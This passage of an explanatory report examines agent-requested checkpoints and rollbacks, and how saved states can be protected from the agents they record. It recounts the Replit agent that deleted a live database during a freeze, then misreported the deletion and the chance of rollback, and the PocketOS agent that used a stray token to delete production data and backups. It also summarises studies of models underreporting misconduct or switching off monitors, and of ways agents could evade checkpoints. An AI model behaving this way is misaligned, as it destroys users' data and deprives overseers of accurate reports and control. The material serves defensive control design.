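| Doesn't notice its mistake | 0.001 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | No |
| Follows planted instructions | 0.001 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 0.06 | No |
| Wants the outcome | 0.5 | −60 | 0 | 1 | −30 | No |
| Wants the outcome and gains from being saved | 0.5 | −60 | 35 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

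An agent that sees the risk will ask for a save even if it has only a slight doubt. With these values of *L* and *c*, it asks whenever *p* is above 1/60, or about 1.7%.

An agent that hasn't noticed its mistake doesn't expect anybody to need the checkpoint, so its estimate of *p* is close to zero, at 0.1%. Making saves ten times cheaper would lower the threshold for asking to 0.17%, which is still above that estimate. If saves were free, the agent would have a reason to ask before every step, but then the company might as well save automatically.

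Instructions planted by an attacker have the same effect on *p*, because the agent believes it is doing its job. The attacker can also raise *c*, for instance by claiming that company policy forbids backups of customer data.

For an agent that wants the accounts closed, *L* is negative because a restore would undo the closures. Reducing the resources a save uses doesn't change this. The more the agent expects someone to discover the change, the stronger its reason not to ask for a save.

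The last row shows that a request can also come from an agent that wants something harmful. The agent may value having a copy of itself in storage, or it may want the delay while a supervisor reads its request. Developers could accidentally produce the same effect by rewarding an agent for asking. A supervisor can learn little about the next step from such a request. Soares and colleagues guard against a similar problem by requiring that an AI have no incentive to cause its own shutdown.

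The system's design also affects *L*. A well-meaning agent loses less in a rollback that keeps its context, like the one Guo and colleagues designed, than in one that wipes it. But if the harness saved the state a minute ago, another copy protects only a minute's work, so *L* is small even for an agent that sees the risk. A request is then useful mainly as information for the supervisor.

Language models don't work through this formula, and their training and instructions may affect their decisions more than any weighing of pros and cons. The formula still shows which obstacles a better tool could remove. A save tool that is simple and uses few resources helps an agent that already has doubts, but it can't give an agent doubts or change its goals.

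### Counting incidents and counting losses

A company could easily overestimate how well agent-triggered saves protect it. Suppose that over a year its agents cause 90 accidents, each costing 1 unit, and 10 deliberate harms, each costing 50. The agents ask for a save before 80% of the accidents but only 5% of the deliberate harms. On average, 72 accidents and half a deliberate harm have a checkpoint from just before them, which is 72.5% of all incidents. As a share of the total loss, the checkpoints cover only

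$$\frac{72 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 50}{90 \times 1 + 10 \times 50} = \frac{97}{590} \approx 16.4\%.$$

Improving the agents' awareness of accidents would barely change this. Even if they asked before every accident, the share would rise only to 19.5%.

All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ratio of accidents to deliberate harms. The two percentages differ only because deliberate harms are assumed to be both more damaging and less likely to prompt a request. The greater damage seems plausible, because an agent pursuing an outcome may persist and choose steps that are hard to reverse. The 16.4% is also generous, since restoring a checkpoint from 10:19 wouldn't recall the emails.

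### Do agents hold back when they could see a risk?

The best evidence on agents that could recognise a risk comes from a test of whether agents quit tasks. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models through 144 simulated tasks involving things like bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one task, the agent had to give a delivery person named Alice Smith access to a building, but it wasn't clear which Alice Smith the user meant. A language model simulated the tools and set up each situation so that a careless agent was likely to do damage.

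The researchers compared three versions of the agent's instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

With the bare option to quit, the models quit 0% to 34% of the tasks, depending on the model, and about 10% on average. With the explicit instructions, they quit 0% to 72%, and about 25% on average. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 34% to 72%, and its safety score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 1.0 without a quit option to 2.2 with the explicit instructions. Across all the models, the explicit instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the low rates with the bare option to a "compulsion to act".

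If agents treat a save tool the same way, a company that only provides the tool will get few requests. It would also have to tell agents when to use it, and some models might ignore those instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, never quit even when given the full instructions.

An agent that quits gives up its task, however, while one that asks for a save loses only a few seconds, so the same agents might ask for saves more readily. A low quit rate can also have a harmless explanation. With the full instructions, GPT-5 quit fewer than 12% of the tasks, but its safety score without a quit option was higher than most other models' scores with one, so it probably handled many of the risks without quitting. Because every task contained a risk, the test can't show how often agents would quit for no good reason.

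### Mistakes that raise no alarm

An agent may discover a mistake when a command fails and returns an error, but many wrong commands run without one. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often this happens when programs apply a model's edits to code, using 640 edits to 224 files. Some edit formats locate the change by quoting existing text. If that text isn't there, the edit fails and the agent finds out. Other formats use line numbers. When the lines had shifted by one, these edits damaged 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time.

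In such cases, nothing in the agent's context would raise *p*. The next tool result reports success, and the agent continues working from a damaged file.

A simple program can catch some of these mistakes before they take effect. Althoubi's checker for shell commands looks for errors such as wrong syntax, missing programs and options that don't exist. In a test on 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones but also flagged 10% of the valid ones. The database agent's command was valid, so a checker of this kind would have let it through.

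An agent might also notice that something is wrong by observing its own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can do this. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a model, then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials when he used the strength and place in the network that worked best. In 100 trials without an injected concept, it never claimed to detect one.

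When the model reported a planted concept, the report was reliable, but it usually missed the concept. It did much worse without a specific question. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. An agent at work gets no such question unless its harness includes one.

These experiments differ considerably from ordinary mistakes, because a misread rule doesn't leave a foreign pattern in the network that the model could detect. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Lindsey found that the two most capable models did best on these tests, so newer ones may do better. For now, the results give little reason to expect an agent to notice its own errors.

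### Do models report their own misconduct?

The closest evidence on agents that knowingly do something wrong is about whether models report themselves. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models 150 questions that tempted them to misbehave. Some were hard maths or science problems with a hint about the answer. In others, the hint looked like a leaked solution. The rest asked for advice and came with stored facts about the user, such as age, that weren't supposed to influence the model's recommendation.

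The models could call a tool that opened a channel to an AI or human monitor. They had to state in the call what they had done, quote the evidence and rate how serious it was. Another model, GPT-5, read each full session afterwards and decided whether the behaviour warranted a report.

When the models were free to choose whether to make a tool call, the number of reports was about 16% of the number of warranted cases. This ratio rose to 87% when they had to make at least one call, and to 147% when their evaluation depended on a call. Since the ratio can exceed 100%, it must include unwarranted reports, so the 87% doesn't mean that the models reported 87% of their misconduct. When required to make a call, gpt-oss-120b reported about 72% of its cases, although only 57% warranted it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still reported only about 22% under the same requirement in the version with two monitors.

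The condition predicts this result when developers raise *b*. The models made more calls, but the calls became less reliable evidence of what had happened.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models never report highly severe misbehaviour, based on the severity that the models themselves stated. GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity, and the models had labelled 474 of those as low. So the models did report serious cases but understated their severity. This is more encouraging for save requests than the headline result, because a request is useful even if its stated reason understates the danger. The harness would have to judge the severity of the next step from other information.

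A second version of the test offered an AI monitor and three human monitors, with tool descriptions that were identical except for labeling the humans as junior, senior and lead. The models mostly chose the AI or the junior monitor and almost never the lead. If agents can choose between a silent save and one that notifies a supervisor, many will probably choose the silent one.

The researchers also made the chosen tool fail on its first two calls. In most runs, the agent switched to another monitor after one failure, and Kimi K2.6 gave up after a single failed call in about a third of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the tool that turns off monitoring in 47% of its runs in the two-monitor version. The reward required only that the model call some tool, and turning off a monitor may have been the easiest way to earn it, so this behavior may not reflect resistance to oversight.

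Models may ask for a save more willingly than they report misconduct, because a report is an admission, while a save request need only mention a risky step. But a save has to come before the harm, whereas a model can report misconduct at any point in a session. The test also used questions and answers instead of long jobs with real effects, and the models may not have regarded using a hint as wrong.

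### Training models to own up

Training can change these rates. In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026), as described by Golchin and Wetter, Bruce Lee, Chen Yueh-Han and Tomek Korbak trained agents to call a reporting tool when they were scheming. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. The reporting call is the nearest thing to a trained save request, because the agent makes it itself during the job.

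Golchin and Wetter object that such training teaches agents how to use a tool but doesn't directly target their willingness to use it. The objection seems weak if the trained agents do report more of their scheming, since a supervisor cares mainly about what they do. It would be stronger if the increase in reporting disappeared in situations unlike the training.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to confess, after a task, which instructions they had violated. A confession comes too late to trigger a save, but it could help the company decide which existing checkpoint to restore.

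A little training on harmless examples can have a surprisingly wide effect. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model answered a school-level question wrongly, then said no when the user asked whether the answer was true. The paper then tested the trained model on longer tasks with a hidden objective, such as sending the user's location to an outside address while organising a day trip. The model's instructions told it to keep the objective secret.

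Afterwards they asked each model whether it had a hidden objective and scored the answers with the F1 measure, which is 1 only if the questioning finds every hidden objective and raises no false alarms. The original model always denied having one and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98, with false alarms in at most 1% of cases.

The result applies only partly to save requests. The model confessed when asked, but an agent with a save tool has to request a save unprompted. The model also carried out the hidden objective as often as before, so its honesty afterwards didn't prevent the harm. The objective came from its instructions, and a model might be unable to describe an aim it had picked up in training, or might be less willing to reveal it. Li and colleagues' training also made the model less obedient to its system instructions in general, with compliance falling from 72% to 61% when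 a user's request conflicted with them. They doubt that this explains most of the effect, though it probably contributed.

Another of their experiments is relevant to mistakes that the agent doesn't notice. They used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong, so it seemed to believe its wrong answers. The wider honesty mostly disappeared when they trained the model to call those answers wrong, which was correct, but much of it returned when they trained the model to stand by its answers. The model apparently generalised the habit of reporting what it believed. That habit can't make an agent ask for a save before a step it believes to be right.

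### Does a harmful model rate itself as harmful?

A supervisor could also ask a model about its general tendencies before giving it a job, and save more often if the answer is worrying. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong quiz answers or insecure code. This made the models harmful in many other ways, such as giving dangerous advice. Retraining them on correct answers or secure code partly reversed the change.

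At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. Across 15 versions, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the more harmful models generally rated themselves as more harmful.

The models' self-ratings matched their behaviour less closely after the second round of training. For the models trained on quiz answers, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The full-size model returned almost to its original behaviour, but the two smaller ones remained considerably more harmful than their self-ratings suggested. If a developer retrains a faulty model instead of rewinding it, the model's self-ratings may therefore improve faster than its behaviour.

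These models also had no apparent reason to hide anything, and many openly chose harmful options when asked what they would prefer. A model that wants to keep its aims secret could give a reassuring answer. Even an honest answer describes a general tendency, but to request a save, a model has to pick out one step.

### When the intention comes from outside

Prompt injection makes it harder for an agent to question its next step, because the agent can come to see the planted instruction as part of its job. Lindsey found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for it.

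An attacker who plants text in a customer record can't alter a model's internal activity so precisely. But the text does change that activity when the model reads it, and the model may then treat the resulting action as its own plan. The hints in Golchin and Wetter's test are closer to a real attack because they were ordinary text in the model's input. They influenced many answers, and the models seldom reported this unless they had to make a call. Nothing marked the hints as hostile, though, and the models might be more alert to an obvious attack.

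Some defences save and restore state without involving the agent. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, saves the files and the agent's protected memory at fixed intervals and restores them when a separate check confirms an injection.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit gave its user wrong information about the safeguard he needed. The user, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

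In its first message, quoted by PC Gamer, the agent said that the database appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared the data. It admitted deleting the database without permission only when Lemkin asked whether it had.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He believed this at first, but on 19 July he wrote that "the rollback did work", according to a report by The Register in the AI Incident Database. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that included database changes.

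SaaStr's account says that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports a more ordinary explanation from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Ignorance would explain the false statement about the rollback quite well. The misleading first message is harder to explain that way, though the agent may not have connected the empty database with its own command.

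The agent also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence about its motives, because models often produce plausible explanations of their behaviour that have no basis in what happened inside them. Most of the public record is one user's posts and screenshots, so the cause will probably stay uncertain.

Under either explanation, an agent like this would be unlikely to ask for a save. If it wrongly believes that nobody can restore the database, it will put *p* near zero even before a step it knows is dangerous. Lemkin also nearly lost his data because of this belief, since he might have given up on recovering it after the deletion. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

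Masad promised to separate the development database from the live one and to improve the rollback system. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to restore the development database from a checkpoint and the live one to a chosen point in time. But Replit warns that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. An agent that learned the 2025 documentation could therefore make the opposite mistake today and assure a user that a rollback will bring the data back.

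### What is a request worth?

Agents don't have to use a save tool every time for it to be worth giving them one, because the requests they do make can be quite informative. If the 100 incidents in the earlier example happened in 10,000 steps, and the agents also asked for a save before 2% of the 9,900 harmless steps, they would make about 270 requests, 72.5 of them before an incident. The chance of an incident would then be about 27% after a request, compared with 1% for all steps, which is easily enough to justify a look at the agent's plan.

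A request for a save is a useful warning only if agents rarely ask without a reason. If they asked before half of the harmless steps, a request would raise the chance that a step is harmful from 1% to just 1.4%. The 147% figure in Golchin and Wetter's test suggests that rewarding every request could make agents ask too often. Developers would have to reward requests before risky steps and discourage the rest, so they would need to tell risky steps from harmless ones during training.

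If training led agents to ask for a save before half of the deliberate harms instead of 5%, checkpoints would cover 54.6% of the loss in the example instead of 16.4%. The results on trained reporting make some improvement plausible. But if an agent does something harmful in training and nobody detects it, the training may reward the agent for keeping quiet.

The absence of a request is much less informative. In the example, it lowers the chance of an accident at a given step from 0.9% to about 0.19%, but it barely changes the chance of deliberate harm, which goes from 0.1% to 0.098%. About 84% of the total loss still comes from steps where no agent asked for a save. A company that cut back its automatic saves because its agents seldom request one would lose protection at those steps.

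## How can saved states be protected from the agent they record?

An agent may not ask for a save before its most harmful steps, so automatic saves have to continue regardless. The agent's requests may add saves but must never replace, delay or cancel automatic ones. If the database agent could overwrite the 10:00 checkpoint with one from 10:21, the company would have no copy from before the bulk change.

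An agent could also delay the next checkpoint indefinitely by running a command that never ends, because Inspect and Planarian both wait for running commands to finish before saving. The harness therefore needs a time limit, after which it freezes the agent and saves anyway.

Even adding a save can delete older ones if the system limits how many it keeps. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. Under a shared limit like this, an agent that requested 20 saves in a row would push out every automatic one. Requested saves should therefore have a separate limit.

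### A deletion that took the backups with it

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when a login failed, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.

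A single request deleted the volume that held the live data. Railway, the company that hosted the database, kept its regular backups on the same volume, and PocketOS's newest other copy was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, but if this one is right, the agent deleted the backups by accident, because one token controlled both the data and the backups.

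Crane wrote his account before the recovery and believed that the backups were gone. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version, in which the deletion made the backups look unavailable and the company later recovered all the data. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but he doesn't say whether the recovery used them. PocketOS had little reason to expect a recovery. Earlier that month, another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

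PocketOS was saved because the agent's request did not destroy every copy. A company should arrange in advance to have a copy that an agent's request cannot destroy.

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by software (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026), as it already did for deletions made on its website. It also emails the owner a link to cancel. The wait helps only if somebody notices in time, and a deletion requested on Friday evening becomes final on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. The delay can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw a volume still listed after deleting it, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it.

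### Who should hold which power?

PocketOS's agent held a power that its task didn't require. For saved states, a company can divide the powers like this:

| Power | Agent | Harness | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | May request extra saves, because it may see a risk first | Saves by fixed rules, because the agent may not ask | May save at any time, because people know of plans and suspicions that the agent doesn't |
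| Read | Sees only dates and labels, because the contents may include passwords | Loads a checkpoint only to restore it, which needs no wider access | May read everything, in order to investigate |
| Delete | Never, because it could remove evidence or the way back | Never, because an attacker might take it over; the storage service removes expired copies | Only after a waiting period and with a second person, because one account can be stolen |
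| Restore | May propose a restore, because it may know where the work went wrong | Carries out approved restores, and automatic ones after ordinary crashes | Decides in all other cases, because a restore can undo corrections |
| Resume | Never, because it would be judging its own fitness | Only after ordinary crashes, under rules set in advance | Decides after any suspected harm, because that requires judgement |

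An agent that can restore backups may also be able to delete them. When a customer restores a database backup on Railway, the service removes every newer backup, so an agent could delete Tuesday's and Wednesday's backups by restoring Monday's. Railway limits this risk by preparing the restored volume first, keeping the old one, and applying the change only after the user reviews and confirms it.

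A strict ban on restores could also leave more tasks unfinished, because agents in *AgentRewind* completed more tasks when they could rewind on their own. The company could keep two sets of copies. The agent would freely restore its own working copies, while the supervisor's copies stayed in a separate store. Before each rewind, the harness would save the current state to that store, so the agent couldn't use a rewind to hide what it had done.

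### Storage and credentials

The storage service has to enforce this division because written instructions are not enough. According to Crane, the PocketOS agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

Write-once storage accepts new copies and prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting them before a set date. Many businesses use it against ransomware, because attackers often delete the backups before they demand money. The lock should last longer than a problem is likely to stay hidden. In the Hugging Face case, the problem stayed hidden for at least 73 days.

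Locked copies make it harder to honour a customer's request to delete personal data. One solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. But anyone who can destroy all the keys can make all the backups unreadable, so the keys need as much protection as the copies.

The harness should run outside the agent's sandbox and use a credential that can only add checkpoints. The supervisor's credentials for restoring and deleting checkpoints should be kept outside both the sandbox and the harness, so that an agent searching its files for a token finds nothing useful. *Agent libOS* applies a similar separation inside its runtime, where restoring or forking requires explicit permission for both the checkpoint and the process.

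People may also misjudge what a credential allows. Crane complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, such as ones limited to a single project, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. A company can check by trying to delete a test backup with every credential its agents could reach.

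### Logs that survive a restore

Because a rollback can erase evidence, Shah and Kathrotia keep the log and the list of active approvals in a store that the agent can't modify. They also make tampering visible with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data, and each record's hash also depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is record number *i* and *H* is the hash function. If somebody alters record 40, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute all the hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one elsewhere.

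Shah and Kathrotia tested their log on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. Their full log, which also covers changes to memory and context, revealed 98.3% with no false alarms. The planted faults were of six kinds the log was designed to reveal, so it would probably miss more in practice. The records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one usually took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

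An agent could still hide the evidence by generating a very large number of events, which Shah and Kathrotia list as an open problem. It could also fill the storage by repeatedly requesting saves. If each checkpoint took 4.4 seconds and 14 MB, as in *RippleCP*, an agent that made requests continuously would use about 275 GB a day. The harness should refuse requests above a limit, record how many it refused and alert the supervisor, while the automatic saves continue.

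### Rehearsing a restore

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover his data. A company can rehearse a restore to find out whether it works before it needs one. Staff load a checkpoint into a sealed sandbox, time the restore, compare the files with the originals, and check that the log is complete and that withdrawn permissions stay withdrawn.

They should also try to delete or overwrite a test checkpoint using the agent's credentials. PocketOS could have learned from such a test that deleting the volume would also delete its backups.

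### Parallax: copies before each destructive action

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) takes control of saving away from the agent. It splits the agent into two programs. One runs the language model and can only propose actions. The other, the engine, checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. The checks start with fixed rules and can go on to a trained classifier, a second language model and finally a person.

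Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, it copies the affected file. The model's side can't prevent or alter this copy, and only a user's command can start a rollback. This satisfies the rule that an agent can't cancel an automatic save. But the design saves individual files, not the agent's context or processes, so it can repair damage but can't return the agent to an earlier state.

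To simulate an agent under an attacker's full control, Fokou left out the model and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the engine. With the default settings, the engine blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and none of 50 harmless actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 harmless ones.

These results are probably too favourable. Early tests revealed gaps, which Fokou closed with new rules and 17 new attack patterns before measuring the final figures. The engine might do worse against attacks that nobody had used to improve it. The test also included only 50 harmless actions, so although none triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 6%.

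Fokou reports tests of blocking attacks but not of rollback, so the claim that Parallax can undo local damage has no experimental support yet. Of the three attacks that got through, a saved copy could have reversed only the one that deleted a temporary file. Of the other two, one sent data to a web address and the other listed the system's settings, which often include passwords.

Two features of Parallax could leave a supervisor without the copy they need. Parallax checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, so it would probably not copy files that the script deletes. It also keeps up to 100 copies by default, for up to 30 days. If it drops the oldest copy when it reaches the limit, an agent could damage a file and then overwrite a harmless one 100 times to push out the copy made before the damage. A guaranteed minimum storage time would prevent this.

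### When the checkpoint already contains the fault

Protecting a checkpoint also preserves any fault in it. Suppose the company saves the database agent every half hour. At 9:40 the agent reads a customer record in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to close inactive accounts, and it copies the instruction into its notes. The 10:00 checkpoint predates the bulk change but contains the note, so an agent restored from it may well close the accounts again. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent saved hidden instructions from one product page to its memory and later recalled them on other websites.

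The newest checkpoint may therefore be the wrong one to restore, as in the document example from *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*. Here the newest one fit for reuse is from 9:30. Supervisors could find it and use it as follows:

1. They trace the bulk change back through the log to the input that led to it, here the customer record.
2. They choose the last checkpoint from before the agent read that input.
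3. They remove the hidden instruction from the database. It is outside the recovery boundary, so the restored agent would otherwise read it again.
4. They run the restored agent several times in a sealed sandbox before they let it resume.

Tracing depends on the harness recording which inputs each note and action came from. When Shah and Kathrotia removed these links from their log, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

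The trial runs can also miss a problem. If an affected checkpoint causes trouble in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that ten runs in a row will look clean. When in doubt, supervisors should restore an earlier checkpoint than seems necessary. Choosing the 9:30 checkpoint over the 10:00 one loses half an hour of work. If there is even a 5% chance that the 10:00 checkpoint is affected, and another incident would take 40 hours to repair, restoring it adds an average of two hours of repair work.

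If the fault is in the model's weights, no checkpoint of the agent will help, and the company has to switch to another model or wait for the developer to fix this one.

A fault can also be older than every remaining checkpoint. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule of daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. With all three, about 13 copies cover up to three months. But if a fault began 73 days ago, there is only about an even chance that a monthly copy from before it still exists. If none does, the company has to start a new agent from the original instructions and bring over only files that somebody has checked.

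### Stolen copies and careless approvals

Each additional copy can also be stolen. A checkpoint of PocketOS's workspace would have contained the token that the agent found, and a locked checkpoint would have kept it for months. Encryption helps, as does replacing credentials regularly so that old ones stop working. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials when an operator halts it, which should also make any copies in old checkpoints useless. Stolen model weights are more dangerous, because the thief can run the model without any of the company's credentials.

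Protected storage doesn't prevent or reverse external effects such as the 4,000 emails. Fokou recommends that a person approve irreversible external actions beforehand. Parallax limits the number of approval requests so that an attacker can't wear people down. It treats a request as refused if nobody answers within five minutes.

Supervisors may approve restores just as carelessly, especially if most of them follow harmless crashes. An agent could then propose a checkpoint that removes a correction or brings back a planted note, and a busy employee might accept it. The harness can make this less likely by listing what the restore would undo, using its own log instead of the agent's description. It should also keep the current state so that the employee can reverse a bad restore. Reversing the restore won't undo anything the agent has done outside the recovery boundary after resuming, so the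 harness should keep the agent's access to email and payments off until someone has checked its first few steps.
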